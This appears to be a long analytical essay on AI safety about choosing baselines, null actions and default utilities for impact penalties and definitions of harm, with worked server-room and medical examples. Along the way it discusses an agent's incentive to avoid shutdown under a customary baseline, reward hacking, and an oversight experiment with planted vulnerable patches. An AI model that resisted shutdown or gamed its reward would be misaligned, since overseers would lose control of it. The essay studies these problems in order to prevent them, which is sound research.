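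Vika suggests another option, which is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, provided that rewards are rare. This handles both examples. Saving the vase earns a reward, so the comparison restarts with the vase off the belt, while opening the door earns nothing, so the comparison still starts with the door closed. But if the designer also gave the agent a small reward for leaving the house, the comparison would restart with the door open, and the agent would lose its reason to close it. The baseline would then depend on how the designer had divided up the reward.

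Naiff and Goel consider a compromise based on time alone. The agent chooses a plan for the next several steps, and the designer compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to undo short-lived effects, such as an open door, but no reason to reverse something it did long ago. This seems sensible to me because, as they note, other people may since have made decisions that rely on the change. If an agent moved a company's files to a new server last year, moving them back would restore the original baseline but disrupt everyone's work. But the compromise still permits bad offsetting within the period and misses harm that occurs after it.

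### Worlds that react to everything

Some problems remain whichever baseline the designer chooses. In a chaotic environment, tiny disturbances grow until the whole state is different, so any action, even walking across a room, leads to a future far from the baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* argues that both the inaction and the stepwise baselines create an incentive towards inaction in such environments. If β is large, the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers β until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage.

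The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they can foresee more of the consequences of crossing the room. Describing the world in coarser terms helps somewhat, but a small disturbance can eventually alter the weather, which shows up in coarse descriptions too. The paper suggests comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. If good weather is just as likely whether or not the agent crosses the room, crossing it has no measured effect on the weather.

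Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, had already used a comparison of this kind to test agents, though not to train them. Their worlds follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and the agent can add and remove living cells. They run each world for 1,000 steps past the end of an episode, once with the agent's effects and once as if it had never acted, and compare how often each kind of cell occupies each location. When a world contains a source of random cells, two runs without any agent still differ by roughly 10 percent of the average number of those cells, so the comparison can't detect very small effects.

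Comparing averages also has a drawback, because harms and rescues can cancel out. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase on the others. But an agent that caught the vase every time the person bumped it, and broke it equally often at other times, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. They would therefore compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but they do not know how to do this anywhere else. So a designer may have to choose between a comparison that exaggerates the effects of trivial actions and one that misses harms offset by rescues.

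### More recent tests

Researchers still use comparisons made at each step. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalize a language-model agent's action based on the difference between the scores a group of overseers gives to that action and to a designated baseline action in the same state.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a drowning child. The task rewards the agent only for reaching a goal, but the agent can smash vats on the way, some of which have a person trapped inside. In one layout the occupied vat stands on the shortest route, so with the task reward alone the agent freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes. Adding a penalty for side effects reduced this to 0.3 percent,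 and the rate was no higher in the other three layouts with a trapped person. Adding a further reward for improving the other person's prospects raised the rate above 99 percent in all four.

Their experiments vary the rewards but not the baseline. Because only the agent moves in these worlds, the starting state, the world without the agent's actions and the world after one more no-op all contain an intact vat with a person inside it. Smashing the vat departs from all three, so switching between these baselines would not have given the agent a reason to help.

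### What depends on the starting point

We can sort the failures by keeping the no-op and the deviation measure fixed and changing only when the comparison starts. The agent stops taking the sushi when the baseline runs forward from the start. It stops putting the vase back when the comparison restarts at each step, but the same change also stops it from closing the door. These failures come from the timing of the comparison. The failures with the box, the trapped person and the chaotic weather occur under more than one baseline, so they must have another source.

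A better null action would not generally fix the failures that come from timing. The starting-state baseline doesn't use a null action. In the other two cases, any null action that leaves the belt and the door alone gives the same result, whether it is silence, an explanation or switching the agent off. A null action that included closing doors would protect the vase in the house, but only because the designer had already decided that open doors were the agent's responsibility.

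So even a privileged null action would not determine a unique baseline. If the facts about the cooling agent had shown that sending no call was doing nothing, the designer would still have to choose between 40 percent and 60 percent. Someone measuring the agent's effect on the electricity bill since installation needs the earlier starting point, while an operator deciding whether to approve its next call needs the later one.

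## How the choice of null action changes an impact penalty

Even with the starting point fixed, the choice of null action can reverse which of two behaviors a penalty favors. In a smaller server room, an agent like the one in the data center has the same four options, and none of them leads to a shutdown. After an hour, the temperature will be 30°C if the agent sends no call, 26°C if it hands over to the operator, 22°C if it stops and the watchdog turns the fans to full speed, and 25°C if it follows its usual policy.

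The designer measures impact as the absolute difference between the actual temperature and the temperature under the null action. She wants to score two options for that hour. The agent could run the fans at full speed itself, which also gives 22°C, or it could send no call.

| Null action | Baseline temperature | Penalty for full speed (22°C) | Penalty for no call (30°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no call | 30°C | 8 | 0 |
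| Hand over to the operator | 26°C | 4 | 4 |
| Stop the process | 22°C | 0 | 8 |
| Follow the usual policy | 25°C | 3 | 5 |

The behavior whose temperature is closer to the baseline gets the lower penalty. The halfway point between 22°C and 30°C is 26°C, so sending no call has the lower penalty for any baseline above 26°C, and full speed has it for any baseline below. The two tie only because the operator brings the room to exactly 26°C. If she settled for 26.5°C, sending no call would have the lower penalty by one point.

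The two penalties add up to 8 in every row because each baseline lies between two outcomes that are 8 degrees apart. So none of these null actions can give both behaviors a penalty near zero.

If the deviation measure works like a distance, switching baselines changes any action's penalty by at most the distance between them. Moving from the operator's 26°C to the usual 25°C changes no penalty by more than 1, while moving from 30°C to 22°C can change a penalty by as much as 8. So a designer can pick any of the candidate null actions if they all lead to similar outcomes. The choice can matter a lot when the outcomes are very different, as they are when a safeguard reacts to the agent's absence.

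The null action can also affect the penalty's units. Turner and colleagues suggest dividing the penalty by the total reward the agent could still earn across all the auxiliary reward functions after a no-op. Suppose that total is 100, and some action lowers it to 90 by making each reward a little harder to earn. The scaled penalty is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1. If the null action were instead a shutdown that left only 5 points attainable, the same action would have a scaled penalty of (90 − 5) ÷ 5 = 17.

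### What a cautious agent ends up doing

Suppose the agent in the server room earns one point for every degree below 30°C and loses β points for every degree of deviation from the baseline. If β is 0.5, cooling always earns more points than it loses, so the agent runs the fans at full speed whichever null action the designer chose. If β is 2, cooling the room below the baseline loses twice as many points as it earns, so the agent cools the room only to the baseline. With the same reward and the same β, that temperature could be 30°C, 26°C, 25°C or 22°C, depending on the null action.

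Overman and Bayati prove a general version of this for their method, in which a language-model agent chooses the action whose usefulness score minus a weighted penalty is highest. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every action other than the baseline incurs some penalty, the agent always takes the baseline action beyond a certain weight. That weight is the largest value obtained by dividing each action's advantage in usefulness by its penalty.

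They use this to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a target, with a controller that raises the weight after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one. The guarantee requires the baseline action to be safe in every state. If it is not, the same theorem implies that a designer who keeps raising the weight as a precaution will eventually get an agent that always takes the unsafe baseline action.

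In one of their experiments, the agent wrote three patches (changes to a program's code) for each of 300 software issues, and the most thorough patch sometimes contained a planted vulnerability. They tried four ways of choosing the baseline patch, and the rate of vulnerable patches stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target with all four. This is good evidence that the controller works, but weaker evidence that the baseline doesn't matter. The controller adjusts the weight to hit the target, and two agents can accept equally many bad patches while choosing different ones.

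### Switched off, never switched on, or handing over

Researchers have defined the null action in ways that would lead to different results in the server room. Krakovna and colleagues equate the no-op with being off for a step, though they acknowledge that inaction could also mean never deploying the agent or following some other baseline policy. Their definition causes no trouble in a gridworld where nothing monitors the agent. In the server room, the temperature reaches 30°C if the agent stays silent, but 22°C if the agent is turned off, because that alerts the watchdog.

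The never-switched-on baseline of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* depends on what people would do without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the signal failed to reach the AI, people would probably just try again. The baseline world might then contain the AI after a short delay, and the server room's baseline could drift from whatever temperature the staff's actions produced in the meantime towards the usual 25°C. They think a designer could make the AI disregard these later attempts, but they leave the details for elsewhere.

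They also worry about effects of the AI's mere existence. News that an AI had done anything at all might influence economic policy or the development of other AIs. They therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is on. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions. This might work for a system that produces a single answer, but an operator who relies on an agent to run her fans will know whether it is on.

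Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, concerns an agent that can delegate to a human at every step. Her baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates, and only falling short of it counts against the agent. In the server room, this means comparing the agent with the operator, who would bring the temperature to 26°C. If cooler is better, an agent that keeps the room at 25°C passes her test, while an impact penalty with the same null action would give it a penalty of 1.

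An agent that always delegates also differs from an absent one. The operator has to be available at every step, and she knows that the decision is hers. If nobody had installed the agent, the company might have hired a second operator or bought a thermostat.

Refusals and random actions are two other candidates for the null action. Naiff and Goel describe ChatGPT's statement that it is not designed for certain conversations as a no-op, although its developers had to train it to respond that way. Many researchers report an agent's score relative to that of an agent that acts at random. Marklund and colleagues note that a random agent in the building game Minecraft would hardly affect anything, but that random actions could do great damage elsewhere. Random output is therefore a poor general substitute for inaction.

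### When doing nothing is dangerous

The self-driving car on a curve is one case of a wider problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, traces it to tasks that need continuous control. A cleaning robot can usually stop safely wherever it is, but the driver of a car on a highway can't safely do nothing. The problem especially affects the stepwise baseline, because it compares each action with letting go of the controls at that moment. Comparing with having done nothing from the start does not always help, because an AI that takes over from a human driver starts with the car already moving.

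In the comments under Vika's 2020 post on baselines, a reader asked whether an impact measure should take account of how good or bad the baseline is. Vika replied that impact measures generally try to avoid such judgments. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

Preventing a crash is a large effect, so it seems right to measure it as one. But an impact penalty is also an incentive. The agent loses reward for preventing the crash, and the designer has to hope that the task reward is large enough to make up for it. The comparison with an agent that nobody deployed also fails in the highway case, because without the AI the human would still be driving and the car would probably stay on the road. The baseline includes the crash only if the null action is to take control and then do nothing.

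A similar problem can affect safeguards for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several that work from outside the model, including POLAR, which blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Blocking a call replaces it with inaction, at least until the agent tries something else. That works well if the call would have deleted a file, but badly if the servers are overheating and the call would have sped up the fans.

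### Safe policies and customary ones

One remedy is to replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, which for the car might be to slow down and pull over. Lindner and colleagues suggest this approach but warn that designing such a policy takes time and is not always feasible. They regard finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there.

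Overman and Bayati tested their method on text adventure games, which offer no option of doing nothing, so they needed a substitute for inaction. In each scene, they used the option with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that minimum as losses. This sensibly avoids blaming an agent for a choice it did not have. But it also makes the baseline safe by definition, even in a scene where every option involves betraying someone, so "safe" here only means that no other option had fewer violations.

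The baseline could also be customary behavior. In the discussion under Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen and using it as the baseline at each step. The penalized agent would then improve on that policy without departing too far from it. In the server room, the usual policy could be the baseline.

All of these baselines involve competent action, so a penalty based on them no longer measures what the agent changed compared with doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about definitions of reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the reward its designer wrote but serves the designer's real aims badly. One definition counts the agent as doing badly if it does worse than a reference policy the researcher chooses. If that policy is good, an agent could do worse and still leave everyone better off than if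 nobody had deployed the agent.

A customary baseline may also make the agent harder to switch off. Turner likes the idea of comparing each outcome with the agent's current situation, but he warns that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that could keep running loses nearly all its ability to earn rewards if it lets someone turn it off, so accepting shutdown incurs a huge attainable utility penalty. The same would presumably apply to any baseline in which the agent carries on as usual, so the designer would need to write an exception for shutdown into the policy.

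### What a norm-based baseline protects

The case for protecting existing practice is that it usually reflects what people want. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons to expect the same of what would happen without an agent: people have already improved their surroundings, they continue to improve them, and evolution has fitted human preferences to conditions on Earth, such as the amount of oxygen in the air. They also mention an exception, which they call contrived, in which people start from a bad state and tend to make it worse. It may be contrived for the world as a whole, but individual companies and professions often have harmful habits.

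A norm-based baseline also protects harmful habits. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and can choose between reactions with different waste products. Their baseline is an idle plant. Suppose the baseline is instead the plant's current practice of releasing ten tonnes of toxic waste a day, and the penalty adds up the change, in tonnes, in each kind of waste. Continuing to release the toxic waste then incurs no penalty. Switching to a reaction that releases ten tonnes of oxygen incurs a penalty of 20, because ten tonnes of toxic waste disappear and ten tonnes of oxygen appear. With the idle plant as the baseline, each reaction would incur a penalty of 10.

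Neither baseline favors the harmless reaction. To make the penalty favor it, the designer has to specify that toxic waste is worse than oxygen, and Lindner and colleagues argue that deviation measures need some such information about value. But the customary baseline also discourages the improvement.

The baseline may also move if the agent can influence what is usual. Suppose the designer compares each month's average temperature with the previous month's. To save electricity, the agent lets the room warm by one degree a month, from 25°C to 30°C, and then keeps it there. With β = 1 and one penalty a month, it loses 1 point in each of the first five months and nothing afterwards, a total of 5 over the year. Against a fixed baseline of 25°C, it would have lost 15 points in the first five months and 35 in the remaining seven, a total of 50.

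The designer could prevent this drift by fixing the baseline at the practice of a particular date. But then the agent would still lose reward for leaving 25°C after the company had installed servers that run well at 30°C. The designer could instead let staff approve each update to the baseline. This seems better than either fixing the baseline or letting it follow current practice, provided that staff don't simply approve whatever the agent has been doing.

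Delegation has a similar problem. An operator who has not set the fans herself for a year may copy the agent's last setting when it hands over to her, so the baseline still depends on what the agent did. The agent cannot influence the baseline in this way if the baseline is a world in which it was never switched on, but after several years it may be very hard to estimate what people would have done in that world.

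### Is an impact penalty still needed?

A designer who can specify a safe, sensible and up-to-date default may seem not to need an impact penalty. She could run the default policy itself. Or, if she knows enough about what matters to choose a good default, she could put that knowledge into the reward. Naiff and Goel concede part of this, since a complete reward function would already penalize every side effect by the right amount.

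The reply is that one tolerable policy is much easier to specify than a complete set of values. The agent in the data center had 104 available actions. Specifying a default policy requires choosing one of them for each situation, while a full ranking could require as many as 5,356 pairwise comparisons. The default also doesn't have to perform the task well. For example, pulling over is tolerable for a car in most traffic, even though a car that always did so would never reach its destination.

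Overman and Bayati's experiments give this reply some support. Always using the baseline patch, which the agent wrote with the least effort, solved 12.0 percent of the software issues and never introduced a planted vulnerability. Their method solved 14.3 percent when the target rate of vulnerable patches was 5 percent, and 19.7 percent when the target was 25 percent. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 percent, but 55 percent of those patches were vulnerable. In one of the text games, the baseline alone earned an average of 35 points, the method earned 49 with a target violation rate of 10 percent, and an agent without the penalty earned 54.

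So an agent under an impact penalty can achieve more than its default policy would, although the gain in the coding task was small at the strict target. A company that could tolerate almost no vulnerable patches might reasonably run the default policy instead.

The comparison of 104 actions with 5,356 pairs also makes the reply look stronger than it is. A penalty needs a deviation measure as well as a default, and together they rank every action. With a baseline of 25°C, absolute difference in temperature gives 22°C and 28°C the same penalty, although 22°C wastes electricity and 28°C may wear out the servers. If that difference matters, the designer has to put more of her values into the measure.

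Naiff and Goel give further reasons to think that the measure is easier to specify than a complete set of values. It only has to be accurate for small impacts, as long as it steers the agent away from large ones. A designer who is unsure can overestimate impact, which makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. People also agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. For example, supporters and opponents of an invasion will both call it a major event. Where people disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate anyone gives.

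These are good reasons to be optimistic about measuring distance from an agreed baseline, but they help less with choosing the baseline. Once an army is marching, people who agree that an invasion is a major event may still disagree about whether calling it off would be a large impact or a return to normal. Overestimating impact can also be risky, because if the baseline is a crash, a higher penalty for departing from it strengthens the incentive to let the crash happen.

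A designer might try to avoid choosing a null action by extending the idea of the highest estimate to null actions, and giving each behavior its largest penalty against any of them. In the server room, the penalties would be 8 for full speed, 8 for sending no call, 5 for the usual policy and 4 for handing over, so the agent would have most reason to hand over. But only the hottest and coldest baselines affect these penalties. If a colleague argued that doing nothing means cutting power to the fans, and the room would then reach 45°C, the largest penalties would become 23 for full speed, 20 for the usual policy, 19 for handing over and 15 for sending no call. Sending no call, which lets the room warm to 30°C, would then have the smallest penalty because the designer included a null action that nobody wants the agent to take.

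## Default actions and default utilities in definitions of harm

Most impact penalties apply to rescues as well as injuries, because both depart from the baseline. A designer who mainly wants to prevent injuries could instead penalize harm, which covers only changes for the worse, but she would still have to specify what the outcome is worse than. Two groups of researchers with AI systems in mind have proposed definitions of harm that make this comparison an explicit input. One definition uses a default action, and the other uses a default utility, a level of well-being that an outcome must fall below before it can count as harm.

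### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the common view that an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. This leaves open what the agent would have done instead, so they add a default action, written ā. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

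- Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced.
- The sum runs over every value y* that this outcome could have had.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) is the probability of that value, given what actually happened.
- U is the person's utility, which may depend on the action as well as the outcome.

The maximum removes the cases in which the default would have been no better for her. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

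Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. To calculate the harm, they assume that three traits occur independently among patients. Half are robust and would recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2.

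Under treatment 1, patients who are resistant and not robust die, a share of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Under treatment 2, allergic patients die, also a share of 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 0.8. If recovery has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected harm relative to no treatment is the share of patients who die but would have recovered untreated. For treatment 1 this is 0, because every robust patient still recovers. For treatment 2 it is the share who are both robust and allergic, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

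Treatment 2 makes up for this harm by saving 0.4 of all patients from death, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1. Each treatment has a net gain of 0.3 over no treatment, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues would have the agent maximize U − λh, where λ is its harm aversion. With any positive λ, the agent prefers treatment 1, as they say doctors do. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no objective that scores only actual outcomes can reliably avoid harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make an agent maximizing it choose an action that does more harm for no extra utility.

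We can use the same three traits to calculate the expected harm relative to other defaults:

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 is harmless compared with no treatment, but it is the more harmful of the two treatments if treatment 2 is the default.

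### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues say that the default action need not be "do nothing", and they offer no general method for choosing it. They treat the default as part of the question, much as a medical researcher has to decide what to compare a new drug with. On their view, "Was this harmful?" has no answer until the context or the speaker supplies a comparison, so their account of harm resembles the contrastive account of causation.

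In one of their cases, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but she leaves the patient untreated and he dies. The natural default is treatment 1. Since he died untreated, he was not robust, so treatment 1 would have had a 60 percent chance of curing him, and the expected harm is 0.6. In another case, a passing bystander with no duty of care leaves the patient untreated. Here they set the default to no treatment, so the harm is 0, even though the patient and his death could be the same in both cases.

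The default can also determine what an AI system does. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages an $80 investment for Alice, whose return has a mean and standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Their default is to leave the investment as it is. The trade always beats this default, so it causes no harm, and an assistant with a harm aversion of 12 chooses it.

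If canceling were the default, the trade would count as harmful whenever Alice ended up with less than $80, which would happen about 38 percent of the time. With the same harm aversion, the assistant would then cancel the investment. Both defaults are plausible ways to leave Alice's money alone.

### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d. Their definition has three conditions:

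- H1: The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- H2: For some alternative action, the agent's action rather than that alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: The alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome than the actual one.

An action harms someone if it meets H1 and H2, and strictly harms her if it also meets H3 for the same alternative. An action can meet H2 without meeting H3 because H2 uses Halpern's simpler definition of causation, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values. The better outcome in H2 may therefore be one that the alternative would not have produced.

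The default utility does its clearest work in a pair of cases about gifts. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. He also considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. Let G be 1 if Batman gives the gift, and let R be 1 if the other person receives it:

- G = 0
- R = G

The two cases have the same equations and the same actual values, and we can let the utility equal R in both. Batman's choice meets H2 and H3 each time, because giving the gift would have left the other person better off. Only H1 can separate the cases:

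| What Batman keeps | Actual utility | Default utility | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf clubs that Robin had no reason to expect | 0 | 0 | No |
| Golf clubs, after giving Robin, his caddy, a set every season | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A tip in the United States | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A tip where nobody expects one | 0 | 0 | No |

The isomorphism problem arises here too, and the default utility plays the same role as a normality ranking does in theories of causation. Richens and colleagues treat the golf clubs similarly by changing the default action. Keeping the clubs is the default for a friend, but handing them over is the default for a shop clerk whose customer has already paid.

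*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the definition to amounts of harm. If d is the default utility and o is the actual outcome, the harm is the largest value of max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)) over the alternative outcomes o′ that meet the causal condition. The default utility can be a level that no available action would reach. For example, Alice owes a 20 percent tip on a $100 bill, so the waiter's default utility is 0.2, but she has only $5 and cannot get more cash. If she leaves the $5, she does not harm him. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

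### The car that could not alert its driver

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model contains. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. A collision would have injured him more severely, but he says he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him.

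Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, F be 1 if the system steers into the fence, and H be 1 if Bob's car hits the stationary one. The system has only two options in the manufacturer's model, which we can simplify slightly to:

- C = 1
- F = C
- H = C and not F

Bob's utility is 1 if he hits nothing, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If F is set to 0, so that the system doesn't steer into the fence, H becomes 1 and Bob hits the other car, which gives him a utility of 0. But under the definition of causation, we can also hold H at its actual value of 0, and his utility is then 1. If the default utility is 1, steering into the fence meets H1 and H2, so the system harmed Bob. It did not strictly harm him, because he would in fact have been worse off if the car had carried on. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified.

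Bob's model has a third option, alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, this would have given him a utility of 1, and the system strictly harmed him. Changing the default utility gives two further possibilities:

| Options in the model | Default utility 1 | Default utility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, or hit the fence | Harm, but not strict harm | No harm |
| Carry on, hit the fence, or alert Bob | Strict harm | No harm |

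The choice of a default action leads to a similar dispute. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the harm to Bob is 0 if the default is to carry on and 0.5 if the default is to alert him.

Beckers and colleagues want to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, without deciding who is right, and their model does this well. However, the manufacturer decided what the system could do. If only built-in options count, a company could avoid findings of strict harm by building cars that cannot alert anyone. Bob's lawyer could reply that the comparison should include a better-designed car, which would move the dispute from what the system did to what its makers did.

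### The allergic reaction

Beckers and colleagues object that, under the rival definition, a default action can never count as harmful. A doctor prescribes the medication that clinical guidelines recommend, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than his original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, although by accident. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the actual and default outcomes are identical, so the rival definition gives a harm of 0.

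With a default utility, the prescription meets all three conditions, because the patient's utility is below that of someone in good health and he would have been better off without the medication. It makes no difference that the doctor did what she should have done.

Richens and colleagues reply that they never called the default action harmless. They say only that no action is harmful compared with itself, which is trivially true. To learn what the medication did to the patient, we should compare it with no treatment, even though treatment is normal. In their model, a patient who dies from treatment 2 had a 50 percent chance of being robust, so the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.5 compared with no treatment and 0 compared with itself.

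This is a good answer for an investigator, who can ask one question about the medication and another about the doctor. It helps less with an agent that maximizes U − λh, because its designer has to fix a default for each situation in advance. The default action always gets a harm score of 0, however badly it turns out. The agent could still avoid the action because of its low utility, but the harm term would give it no further reason.

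Definitions that use a default utility have a different gap, because they count no outcome at or above the default as harmful. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, Bob has $1, Alice steals a larger sum from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve then gives him the amount Alice took. Bob ends up with $1 again. If the default is $1, the definition implies that Alice did not harm him. To count the whole theft as harm, we would have to set the default at $1 plus the amount Alice stole.

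They also mention a lottery winner who is still rich after a thief takes half of the jackpot. We could reply that the default should rise to the full jackpot once the winner owns it. That seems sensible, but the default would then depend on what a person owns rather than on how well her life is going.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues add that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which they find unacceptable. They take recovery as the default and consider all the alternatives together. Treatment 2 then harms the 20 percent of patients who die after receiving it, because it causes all of their deaths. Treatment 1 harms 16 percent, because 20 percent die after receiving it and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. Treating nobody would harm 46 percent, the patients who die but would have been saved by at least one of the treatments.

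The objection is weaker than it looks, because Richens and colleagues have an agent weigh harm against benefit rather than only minimize harm. On their combined measure, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 2 if λ is below 3. If λ is above 3, the agent would leave patients untreated even though more of them would die.

They have their own objection to the 16 percent figure. Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would, and people normally call such a medicine less effective, not harmful. Both usages seem reasonable, because a regulator approving a drug may want to know whom it hurts, while a family may want to know why the doctor didn't use the drug that would have worked.

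### From doing nothing to what people may expect

A default utility removes the need for a null action in one respect. Suppose that, on the evening when the heat suddenly rises in the data center, the customers' utility is 1 if the servers stay up and 0 if they shut down, and the default utility is 1. If the cooling agent sends no call, it harms the customers, because its usual call would have kept the servers running. We can reach this verdict without deciding which of the agent's four options counts as doing nothing.

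But setting the default utility at 1 needs a justification. A hospital whose contract guarantees that the servers will run has a strong claim to that default, but a hobbyist on a free trial whose terms allow for outages may not. If her default utility is 0, the same silence does not harm her. Beckers and colleagues reason this way about the golf clubs when they say that nothing suggests Robin is "entitled to expect" them.

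Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for finding the default utility, and they treat disagreement about it as a strength of their definition. For example, suppose an AI system misses an operable tumor in a brain scan and the patient dies. A human would probably have found the tumor, but the system is more accurate than humans overall. The hospital may therefore say that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. The family may instead compare the patient's death with the life he would have had if a person had read the scan. Beckers and colleagues represent this as a disagreement about the default.

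The normative choice has therefore moved from what the agent would do to what other people may expect. This is some help to anyone who wants to exclude the designer's norms, because contracts, laws and customs can create expectations that the designer did not choose. But those norms can still influence expectations, since companies write their own terms of service and their products affect what people get used to.

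A default based on what people are used to can also change which option counts as less harmful. In *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores him to full health (utility 1) or kills him (utility 0). Suppose the chance of death is 10 percent. If full health is the default, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery. If the patient has got used to the medication and 0.5 becomes the default, the expected harm is 0 for medication and 0.05 for surgery, so medication is less harmful. An agent that minimized harm would then have little reason to improve a condition that people had learned to accept.

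Choosing a default utility can also raise the question of what happens when nobody interferes. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passerby, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They set the default as everyone staying in their current state of health, and conclude that taking the organs harms Billy while leaving him alone harms nobody. This works if a dying patient's current state includes the death that will follow from it. If the current state just means being alive, each patient's death falls below the default, and leaving Billy alone harms five people because taking his organs would have prevented their deaths. Gallow's example of the poisoned man raised the same difficulty.

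Their definition also depends on a theory of actual causation, which may need defaults of its own. In a longer version of the paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) describe an officer who can order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier will obey, and the other is a spy who will do the opposite, so the victim dies either way. It seems fine to say that the officer caused the death if he gives the order, but much less plausible if he doesn't, although the causal structure is the same. They note that appealing to norms could separate the cases, but set the problem aside because it is not specific to harm.

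### Comparing actions in pairs

Later work mostly still defines harm by an explicit comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system's decision would cause relative to a baseline decision, and uses the system's observed behavior to derive limits on its beliefs about that harm. An observer who chose a different baseline would be estimating a different belief.

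Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm for pairs of actions. Their harm rate is the probability that a person in state x does worse under action a than under a reference action a′:

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

The agent's reward is the outcome minus β times this rate. The designer can specify the reference action in advance or take it from an existing policy. The method also assumes that the actions can be ordered, for example by how aggressive each treatment is.

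In their opening example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery at both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the choices leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter. Choosing medication never counts as harm because medication is the reference. Yet surgery has the higher total at the second time too, so at least one patient would have done better with it. If surgery were the reference, medication would count as harming that patient.

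Li and colleagues also tested their method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. They sorted the drug combinations into four groups and used one group as the reference. A policy trained to maximize outcomes alone had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8 percent. With β at 5 and each patient's two possible outcomes assumed to be uncorrelated, their method had an average outcome of 5.11 and a harm rate of 8.1 percent. So the penalty can greatly reduce harm, as they define it, while moderately lowering the average outcome. They varied β and the assumed correlation but kept the same reference group, so we cannot tell from these results how much the policy depends on that choice.

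Pairwise comparisons can also go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
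| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

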